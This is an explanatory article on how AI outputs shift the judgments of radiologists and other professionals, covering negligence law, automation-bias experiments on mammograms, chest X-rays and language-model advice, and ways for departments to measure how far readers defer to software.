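# Preserving independent professional judgment when working with AI: workflows, legal protections and negligence review

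## Independent judgment, AI advice and professional negligence

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions the professionals themselves have to decide, such as whether a scan shows cancer, what dose to prescribe or which cases support an argument. Independent judgment here means a conclusion that a professional reaches from the case itself, without influence from the AI output. People who see a machine's answer tend to move towards it, and the law of negligence, which lets a patient or client claim compensation for careless work, can penalise professionals who do not.

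In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department late at night after a fall. He takes a blood thinner because he has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. Software that checks CT scans for bleeding flags a thin bright band on his head scan, along the tentorium, a fold of membrane inside the back of the skull. The radiologist thinks the band is thickened membrane, which can look much like blood. She reports no bleed, and the man goes home and keeps taking his blood thinner. Two days later his daughter finds him unconscious. The band was blood, the bleed has grown, and he survives with lasting brain damage. His lawyers will argue that the radiologist rejected correct advice.

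Suppose instead that the band really is thickened membrane. The radiologist suspects this but reports a bleed because of the flag on her screen. The ward stops the blood thinner, a clot forms, and the man has a stroke. This time the complaint is that she followed wrong advice.

Both versions are plausible. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* compares the two on emergency CT scans. The software mislabelled several things as bleeding, including thickened membranes, calcium deposits and ordinary blood vessels. The residents (doctors in specialist training) missed some bleeds, including thin ones along the tentorium, and the software caught some of the bleeds they missed.

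*Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a policy paper from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, describes the same dilemma. A clinician who rejects a sound AI output may face an allegation of negligence. One who follows an unsound output may become a "liability sink", the obvious target for damages, partly because the patient has difficulty claiming against anyone else. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it mainly covers tangible goods, and standalone software does not fit easily. Medical Protection has an interest here, since it wants Parliament to extend that liability to AI developers. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) argues that negligence law can already assign some of the blame to a hospital that deployed a tool irresponsibly or a manufacturer that overstated what it could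 do. She may well be right, but a claim is still likely to start with the radiologist whose name is on the scan report.

### What independent judgment is, and what passes for it

In both versions of the case, the radiologist had formal authority to make the final decision, as the human usually does. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), an analysis of English law, treats the clinician throughout as the "legally accountable decision-maker". We can infer very little from this authority about how the radiologist reached her decision.

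A radiologist with forty scans in the queue and a red box on the screen has full authority to disagree with the software but little practical ability to do so. Disagreeing takes time to look again, the skill to spot what the software may have got wrong, and an employer who does not punish dissent. It also takes information about the output. A bare figure such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" gives a doctor almost no basis for disagreeing. Berz proposes that the display show which features of the patient drove the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient falls outside the range of the system's training data.

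A doctor can also form her conclusion before she sees whether the AI has flagged anything on the scan. She can still reason from the scan alone after seeing a flag, but it is hard to show that she did, even to herself, because nobody can say for certain what she would have thought without it.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output is separate from having the authority to act on that judgment, and a clinician can have either without the other. A trainee might write down her own reading before the software runs, then find that under hospital protocol someone else makes the decision. A senior consultant might have the authority, time and confidence to overrule the software, yet never look at a scan without its overlay.

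Legal writing tends to blur these distinctions. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021), writing about American law, state that physicians have a duty to apply their field's standard of care independently, whatever an algorithm's output. A doctor could meet that duty after seeing the output, as long as she did her own reasoning. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's guide to a recent statement on English law, warns that failing to put a "human in the loop" to oversee AI outputs is likely to be negligent. A human who reads the AI's answer first and then agrees with it is also in the loop. A rule that requires a responsible human can therefore be met even if nobody has formed a view of the case without the AI's influence.

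### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, or errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

Two invented cases from Medical Protection show the difference between errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong AI advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician misses something the AI did not flag. In the first, a 69-year-old woman on long-term warfarin, a blood thinner, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI dosing system recommends an increase, and her general practitioner follows it. A week later she is in hospital with a bleed that needs surgery and intensive care. In the second, a 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months. AI screens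 his chest X-ray and highlights nothing. The consultant radiologist, reassured, reports no significant abnormality beyond a prominent shadow that he attributes to the aorta. Six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and a second look at the first X-ray reveals an abnormality that called for further investigation. The omission is harder to notice at the time because there is no advice on the screen to question.

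Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgment. A colleague's guess can cause it as well as software can, and it can affect even someone who checks. Suppose the software estimates the volume of a bleed at 30 millilitres. A doctor who would have measured 22 by hand without seeing that estimate may instead settle on 27 and feel that she has confirmed the result. Because she did check, a rule that only tells professionals to verify AI output may address automation bias but not anchoring.

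The radiologist who wrongly dismissed a real bleed fell into neither trap. She may have trusted the software too little, perhaps after a run of false alarms, and Berz notes that undue scepticism distorts clinical decisions just as misplaced trust does. The purpose of preserving independent judgment is therefore to provide a second opinion formed independently of the AI's, not to make professionals disagree with AI more often.

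### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is the part of civil law that compensates people for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The injured person (the claimant in England, the plaintiff in the United States) must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. In England the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

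In medicine, a duty of care is easy to establish. A&O Shearman reports that a radiologist who reviews a patient's scan owes that patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI. In the United States, too, a malpractice suit starts from the relationship between patient and physician, according to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*.

Most of the argument about AI concerns breach. Liability, as Berz explains, arises from a failure to make a reasonable choice, so a competent radiologist can miss a bleed without being liable. Courts judge that choice against the standard of care, the level of skill and care that the law requires of a professional in the circumstances, which depends heavily on what other members of the profession would do. England applies the Bolam–Bolitho test, which protects conduct that a responsible body of peers would support, provided that support withstands logical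 scrutiny. American courts have a similar rule, the respectable-minority doctrine.

Causation depends on what would have happened if the professional had taken proper care. If the man would probably have suffered the same brain damage even had the radiologist reported the bleed that night, the claim fails, however careless the reading. AI can make this harder to establish. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), another law firm's briefing, points out that a patient who alleges that a tool was misused may struggle to show what it would have generated if used properly. Damage is the harm itself, and a patient who comes to no harm has no claim, even if the radiologist wrongly dismissed a flag.

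Judges and jurors cannot read CT scans, so they rely on other radiologists to testify as expert witnesses about what a reasonable radiologist would have done with this scan and this software. The answer is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", in the words of the English statement quoted by Clyde & Co. Guidance from professional bodies also counts as evidence.

Who weighs expert evidence in a malpractice case depends on the country. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* explains that in the United States a lay jury commonly has to choose between experts retained by the two sides, while in Germany the court routinely appoints its own. *Malpractice in Radiology* reports that jury trials of malpractice claims are less common in the United Kingdom. In England, a judge ordinarily decides alone and gives written reasons,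 whereas a jury mostly returns a verdict without reasons. A radiologist with a good but technical reason for rejecting an AI flag would probably prefer a judge.

The defendant may be the National Health Service (NHS) trust, the public body that runs the hospital, rather than the radiologist. A trust is liable for its employees' negligence and also owes patients a duty of its own that it cannot delegate. The court still has to examine what the radiologist did.

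Courts have hardly tested any of this. Phillips observed in June 2026 that no body of case law yet applies negligence to medical AI. The closest thing England has is the statement that both law firms summarise, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which a team of barristers and other lawyers published in July 2026. It does not bind courts, but it may carry weight because, according to the taskforce, English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as reported by the legal news site Legal Futures. The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with harms caused by AI. It adds that a professional may be negligent for not using AI at all, if a reasonable colleague of similar rank and specialism would have used it.

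### Why the pressure may run towards the AI's answer

Before the software arrived, a trial over the missed bleed would have depended on whether a faint band was obvious or subtle, with an expert on each side. Now the file also contains a time-stamped flag on the exact spot. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the American radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed long ago that once someone points out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the trained specialist who missed it. This is hindsight bias. An AI flag points out the abnormality before any trial, so the radiologist cannot argue that nobody noticed it.

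The court also sees a very unrepresentative sample of a doctor's decisions. A textbook breast-screening example from Berz shows why. Suppose 1 percent of women have cancer, and the test detects 90 percent of cancers (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women (so its specificity is 91 percent). Among 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy women. A positive result therefore means cancer in 90 cases out of 981, or about 9 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any AI flag for a rare condition. A doctor who dismisses such a flag will usually be right, and a healthy woman has no reason to sue over a dismissed false alarm. Claims over dismissed flags come from the 90 women with cancer, so they involve only cases in which the AI was right and the doctor overruled it.

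Disagreeing with an AI tool also takes more paperwork than agreeing with it. Berz argues that a clinician who relies on a tool starts from a position of reasonable practice if it has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS. A clinician who departs from the tool is not negligent for that alone, but she needs a clinically reasoned explanation. The software may store its output automatically, but she has to record her reasons herself. If she doesn't, the file may show an unexplained contradiction between her decision and the tool's output. English courts can draw inferences against a party that had a duty to keep records and left a gap in the evidence by failing to keep them.

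Clinicians also face legal pressure not to defer to AI, because blind reliance on an output that contradicts the clinical signs may itself fall below the standard of care. A radiologist who fears both claims can, for example, ask for a repeat scan in a few hours, so some of the legal pressure may lead to extra tests instead of agreement with the AI. Nobody will know how much weight a court would give to a flag on file until courts hear such cases. But professionals have to act on their best guess now, and it is easier to convince a jury that someone was negligent for ignoring a correct flag than for relying on a wrong output.

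### Seven designs for keeping judgment in play

Some of the proposed remedies change what the professional sees and when. Others change what can happen to her afterwards.

- An unaided first read has the professional record an assessment before the AI output appears, which protects a conclusion that the AI cannot have shaped.
- AI as a second reader assesses the same case separately from the human, with a set procedure for disagreements. It protects the separateness of the two opinions, so that one reader's mistake does not become the other's.
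- A recorded override sets down why the professional did not follow the AI, and protects her reasoning from a court that would otherwise see only the outcome.
- Protective statutes shield a professional who departs from AI advice from some or all of the legal or workplace consequences, and so protect her willingness to do it.
- Scheduled practice without AI protects the skill itself, since authority to disagree is worth little to someone who can no longer read a scan unaided.
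- Device labels and intended-use limits state what a tool is for, who should use it and how. They protect the boundary between the questions it can help with and those it cannot.
- Professional verification rules make checking AI output a duty of the profession, and protect the time and effort that checking takes from an employer or client who would prefer to skip it.

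## How AI output shifts a professional's judgment

To measure how far a wrong AI answer can shift a professional's judgment, researchers need cases where they know the AI is wrong. Such cases are scarce in ordinary work, and some are discovered only years later, so researchers deliberately include them in experiments. Some use real scans that a commercial product misread, and others invent the AI output.

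### Wrong prompts on mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial tool that outlines suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases the tool got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases (false negatives) and marked something suspicious in 14 women who had no cancer (false positives). It was right about the other 32, of which 26 were cancers.

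Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the typical reader found about ten without AI (median sensitivity 71%) but only five or six with it (39%).

The 14 false alarms had the opposite effect. Specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers cleared more of the healthy women after seeing the software's incorrect marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one such woman. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read her mammogram without the software. Two did so after the software had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10, perhaps because scores that low reassured them.

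Both results mean that readers recalled fewer women. Some of the drop in sensitivity could therefore have come from readers becoming less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which was always the round with AI. The set included only six healthy women whom the software had correctly cleared, too few to check this. A 2004 experiment avoided the problem by using separate groups of readers. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports that in that experiment, when older detection software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used the software reported cancer, compared with 46% of those who worked without it. So the Nottingham result is probably in the right direction, even if 32 points overstates the effect.

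Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues found an even steeper fall in accuracy in 2023. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next about a breast finding. For each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

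*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Bernstein and his colleague Grayson Baird complained in The Brown Daily Herald (*Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*) that Dratsch's team never had the radiologists read the same cases without AI, so these numbers compare mammograms with a right suggestion to different mammograms with a wrong one. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy on the first group, and the second group may have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the study with strong internal validity, but their objection seems correct about the size of the effect.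 Experienced readers' accuracy did fall less, though they might also have done better on hard cases without AI.

### Chest X-rays and a fake AI

Bernstein and colleagues compared radiologists' decisions with and without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a made-up AI system labelled every X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers deliberately made 12 labels wrong, marking four patients with cancer "normal" and eight without it "abnormal". They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for having partly guessed the study's purpose.

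In each session with AI, the researchers told the radiologists either that the AI result would stay in the patient's file or that the system would delete it. In one of these sessions, a box outlined the suspicious area on X-rays labelled "abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
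| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed the four cancers, but when the AI wrongly showed "normal", they missed them in a fifth to a third of readings. They also followed the AI's false alarms, unlike the Nottingham readers. The displays may explain the difference, since a score of 10 out of 100 is easier to discount than the word "abnormal" alone.

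The effect of the boxes is harder to interpret. Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, although the cancers they missed had no box because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on the flagged X-rays and leave more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same 90 X-rays three times.

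### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models such as ChatGPT give written advice, and the doctor can usually choose whether to ask for it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

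Physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed group may never have seen the errors.

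Like Dratsch's experiment, this trial compared bad advice with good advice. It had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of any help from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation that did include a baseline, in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals well below that baseline.

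A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging, but the traffic light is another machine output that physicians may rely on, and it will be green for a wrong answer if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake.

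### Less visual search

A reader who expects the software to mark cancers may search less thoroughly where it has marked nothing. The Nottingham team tested this by using eye-tracking cameras to record fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot). On the cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers interpret this as less search effort and fewer pauses when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

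However, that difference amounts to less than one fixation over 25 seconds, the median reading time for a case with no prompts. One missed fixation is unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues distinguish perceptual errors in breast imaging, where the radiologist fails to spot the abnormality, from cognitive errors, where she spots it but misinterprets it. We cannot tell from an average fixation rate which kind occurred.

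The cameras also recorded slightly shorter fixations on the false positives, 0.54 seconds against 0.56, which the researchers interpreted as a quicker, more superficial look at the prompts. AuntMinnie reported this figure for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives it for the false positives. When the software was right, fixation behaviour did not change.

Following the software's marks can also be a good way to search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Following the marks becomes dangerous when the cancer is in the part of the breast that gets less attention. Software makers could lower the threshold so that the tool leaves fewer cancers unmarked, and the Nottingham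 researchers want them to prioritize this. A lower threshold would also produce more prompts, and cases with four or more prompts took a median of 34 seconds to read, nine seconds longer than cases with none.

### Deference under uncertainty

A radiologist can search the whole image, find a faint band, remain unsure what it is and accept the software's answer. This is often sensible. If the software is right about faint bands more often than she is, she will make fewer mistakes by moving towards its answers, though she cannot tell which of them are wrong.

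According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI output as it becomes harder to check, and trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, once on their own and once with AI support. Their performance improved overall with AI, but wrong AI advice overturned correct independent judgments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, and it strengthened the experts' anchoring on the AI's estimate.

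Experts with more experience and more belief in their own ability depended less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore poor evidence that she reached it herself. Drawing on his work as a breast radiologist, Pesapane similarly argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists know when they are tired but can't detect their own automation bias, which is "invisible from the inside".

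There is only weak evidence that doctors can spot an AI's wrong answer when it shows its reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians received a language model's answers about rare blood disorders. They did no better when they then saw the model's reasoning behind a biased answer, although the statistical estimates are extremely imprecise. The timing of the AI's suggestion may matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

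### Fear of a recorded disagreement

A doctor may also disagree with the AI and report its finding anyway. The radiologist who called a bleed because of the flag still suspected that the band was thickened membrane. She followed the flag because she worried about how a report that contradicted it would look if she turned out to be wrong.

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether keeping a record of the AI result affects radiologists' decisions, telling them either that it would stay in the patient's file or that the system would delete it. When the AI wrongly labeled healthy patients "abnormal", radiologists sent 86.0% of them for a CT if the result would be kept and 80.5% if it would be deleted, a statistically significant difference. The rates of missed cancers were 33.0% and 26.7%, a similar gap that could easily be due to chance. Baird told The Brown Daily Herald that even a doctor who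 had been right a hundred times might worry about being wrong once, because "That one time is now in the patient's file".

On this evidence, the effect is real but small. With five radiologists and eight patients, there were 40 readings, so 5.5 points is about two readings. With no AI, the figure was 51.4%, so most of the rise happened even when the radiologists believed that no record would be kept. Fear of leaving a record can therefore explain only a little of the deference in this experiment.

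Fear of liability could explain more in a hospital than in the study, where nobody could be sued. The radiologist whom the researchers excluded had not noticed the instruction about keeping or deleting results. A clinician who has faced a claim may respond much more strongly. No experiment can ethically reproduce that experience, so we can only guess how large the effect is in practice.

### How far the results carry over to practice

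Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham set had cancer. In a North American screening population, the figure is around 0.4%, or one in 250, according to Dr Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He adds that readers are more likely to miss a cancer when the disease is rarer. Frequent cancers keep readers alert, so the experiment may understate how easily readers in routine screening become less vigilant when the AI flags nothing.

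Planted errors are also far more common in these experiments than real errors should be in practice. The AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases in Nottingham, 12 of 40 in Dratsch's main set and 12 of 90 in Bernstein's. Readers who notice that many mistakes will probably trust the tool less, which would again make the experiments understate the effect of each error. But the total harm depends on how often errors occur. Suppose 40 women in 10,000 have cancer, the software misses four of those cancers, and its failure to flag them lowers readers' sensitivity on those four by the full 32 points. Readers would then miss between one and two extra cancers per 10,000 women.

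The software may help readers find more than that among the other 36. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that in a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported screening and 73.8% with standard double reading. AI can badly mislead readers on the cases it gets wrong and still leave patients better off overall.

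The samples are very small. Bernstein's figures for missed cancers come from five radiologists and four patients, and the Nottingham readers had little experience of working with AI and used one company's product. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the artificial setting probably reduced the effect, and that it is larger in clinics. Their readers were less tired than on a normal shift, which supports this argument. But the readers saw single frontal images with no patient history, and a doctor who knows the patient's symptoms has more reason to reject a wrong label.

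Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The computer readings were simple and automated, using technology much older than today's AI.

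### Measuring the effect in a department

These studies can't give a hospital its own figure, which depends on its software, patients and staff. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in an editorial on the Nottingham study that Hall quotes, advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a set of its own cases, since a software update can change performance without anyone noticing. Such tests would detect a failing tool, but not whether radiologists have stopped checking one that works well. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output as reliably as hospitals assume.

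To measure how the software affects doctors' judgment, a department has to record the AI's answer, the doctor's answer before she sees it, and her final answer. Later it adds the correct answer, from surgery, a biopsy or follow-up. The useful cases are those where the doctor and the AI disagreed at first.

In a hypothetical example, a department reads 1,000 head scans, each of which either shows a bleed or does not. The radiologists' first answers are right on 900 scans. The software is also right on 900, but it disagrees with the radiologists on 160.

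| Invented figures for 160 disagreements | Radiologist kept her answer | Radiologist switched to the software's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right, software wrong (80 scans) | 60 stayed right | 20 went from right to wrong |
| Radiologist wrong, software right (80 scans) | 40 stayed wrong | 40 went from wrong to right |

The right-to-wrong rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The wrong-to-right rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If nobody changes an answer that matched the software's, the department is right on 920 scans, 20 more than before. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see a gain of two percentage points but not that the software's output had led radiologists to abandon 20 correct answers.

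A department needs to know both how often radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's output and how often they change a wrong answer to a right one. Radiologists who ignore the software will have a right-to-wrong rate of zero, but they will also never use it to correct their own mistakes. If the two rates are equal, radiologists switch as readily when the software is wrong as when it is right, which suggests that they cannot tell its good advice from its bad.

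The reversal rate also depends on the denominator. Those 20 reversals are 25% of the scans on which the radiologist was right and the software wrong, but only 2% of all scans. A local figure is comparable with Aubreville's 7% only if both are calculated the same way. Splitting the table by type of error also helps, because a department's readers may dismiss false alarms but still miss bleeds that the software fails to flag.

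Some of the 20 would have changed anyway, because radiologists sometimes give a different answer when they read the same scan twice without AI. If 5% of correct answers become wrong on a second reading, four of the 80 would have gone wrong without the software. A department can estimate this rate by having radiologists re-read a sample of scans with the AI switched off.

For measurements, the department can calculate how far the doctor moved towards the AI's number:

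weight on the AI = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a doctor measures a bleed at 22 millilitres, sees that the software measured 30, and settles on 27. She has moved five of the eight millilitres towards the software's answer, which gives that answer a weight of about 0.63. A weight of zero means that she ignored the software, and a weight of one means that she adopted its answer. Aubreville's analysis is also based on a weighted average. A high weight is no problem if the software measures better than she does, so the department still has to compare her first measurement and the software's with the true volume.

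Ordinary work may include too few software errors to fill the top row of the table, particularly for rare conditions. The department can solve this by adding test cases to the normal worklist, using old scans with a known outcome, including some that the software misread. Half the radiologists see a given misread scan with the software's wrong output and half see it with no output, so the difference between the groups shows how the output affected their readings. The staff should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are, and somebody has to make sure that no test report reaches a real patient's file. Most of the test scans should be ones that the software read correctly, or the radiologists will become suspicious of it during the test.

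The test needs a reasonably large number of seeded readings. If wrong output misleads radiologists in five of 20, the rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. With 20 of 80, the interval narrows to between 17% and 36%, and even that assumes the readings are independent, although several will come from the same radiologist. A test of this size could detect a collapse like the one in Nottingham, but not whether last month's software update had made a department's readers slightly more deferential.

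## Deciding which tasks need an independent human judgment

A separate human judgment takes professional time, and no hospital or law firm has enough to make one for every task. It is worth making only if the professional catches errors that the AI makes and someone can then tell which of the two is right. A radiologist's separate reading of a scan adds nothing if the radiologist misses the same bleeds as the software, or if the ward believes the software whenever the two disagree.

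### How often both miss the same case

Suppose a radiologist reading alone misses 25% of cancers and the software misses 20%. The share that both miss depends on how far their errors coincide:

share missed by both = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Here m1 and m2 are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation of their errors. The product m1·m2 is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is the extra overlap that appears when the two readers find the same cancers difficult.

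If the errors are uncorrelated, both miss the same 5% of cancers (0.25 × 0.20). If ρ is 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × √(0.1875 × 0.16), or about 0.087, to about 13.7%.

| Per 1,000 cancers | Uncorrelated errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both find it | 600 | 687 |
| Only the software finds it | 200 | 113 |
| Only the radiologist finds it | 150 | 63 |
| Both miss it | 50 | 137 |

The software alone misses 200 cancers. If errors are uncorrelated, the radiologist finds 150 of those, but an arbiter has to settle 350 disagreements. An arbiter who always sides with the software is right in 200 of them (57%) and finds no more cancers than the software alone. Always siding with the radiologist leaves 250 cancers undetected, which is worse than using the software alone. Arbitration therefore improves on the software only if it is right more than 57% of the time. With ρ at 0.5, that threshold rises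 to 64%, and even a perfect arbiter can find only 63 of the cancers the software missed. A department could skip arbitration and investigate every patient whom either reader flags, but then healthy patients would be investigated because of false alarms from both.

Anchoring makes two readers share more mistakes, even when they would have made quite different ones on their own. If the radiologist were swayed as much as the Nottingham readers were, she would miss 122 (61%) of the 200 cancers that the software misses, up from 58 (29%). The disagreements that would have shown which scans need another look also disappear. Seeing the software's marks would help her find some of the cancers she misses alone, but if she copies the software completely, the pair misses the same 200 cancers that the software misses without her.

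A department can estimate ρ by recording unaided answers and solving the formula for ρ. In the invented department with 1,000 head scans, the radiologists and the software were each wrong on 100 scans, and both were wrong on 20 of the same scans. Only ten shared errors would be expected by chance, so ρ is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.11.

### Shared evidence

Errors also coincide when both readers rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's answer as new evidence although it partly repeats what she already knows, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose she thinks a bleed is as likely as not until a bright band on a scan makes her 70% sure of one. The software also gives 70%, based on the same band. Its answer adds no new evidence, but if she treats it as independent, she multiplies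 the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and becomes 84% sure.

In their model, the benefit of AI help is the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus the harm from using it badly. When little of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, help from even a weak AI is worthwhile. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is best to hide its output until it improves. With high overlap, AI assistance is never the best option, and the person should decide unaided until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three situations, a sufficiently capable AI does best alone, unless people learn to use it better. This is theory, and correlation neglect is only one way people misuse advice, but it shows that an informative AI can still make a decision worse.

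### Experiments on combining people with AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists seemed to treat the AI's predictions as independent of their own information and to give them too little weight. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

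Radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's, whereas the ideal weight for independent evidence is 1 on each. At a weight of 0.26, an AI estimate of 90% raises an undecided radiologist's estimate from 50% to only about 64%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares these data with a new experiment on belief updating and finds the same neglect of AI advice in both.

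This finding can be consistent with the experiments in which wrong AI output led readers to abandon correct answers, because the same radiologist can adjust too little when the software is right and still adjust enough to be wrong when it is not. Radiologists also differ widely in how much weight they give the software, which an average obscures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

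Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a coarse measure of reading accuracy. To determine which explanation is correct, the hospitals would need to find out whether the radiologists or the software had been right when they disagreed.

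A newer experiment from Munich also found no overall gain in accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI tools. Three radiologists read faster with AI, and four felt more confident. When looking for fluid around the lungs and for nodules, some radiologists were less accurate with certain tools because false positives increased.

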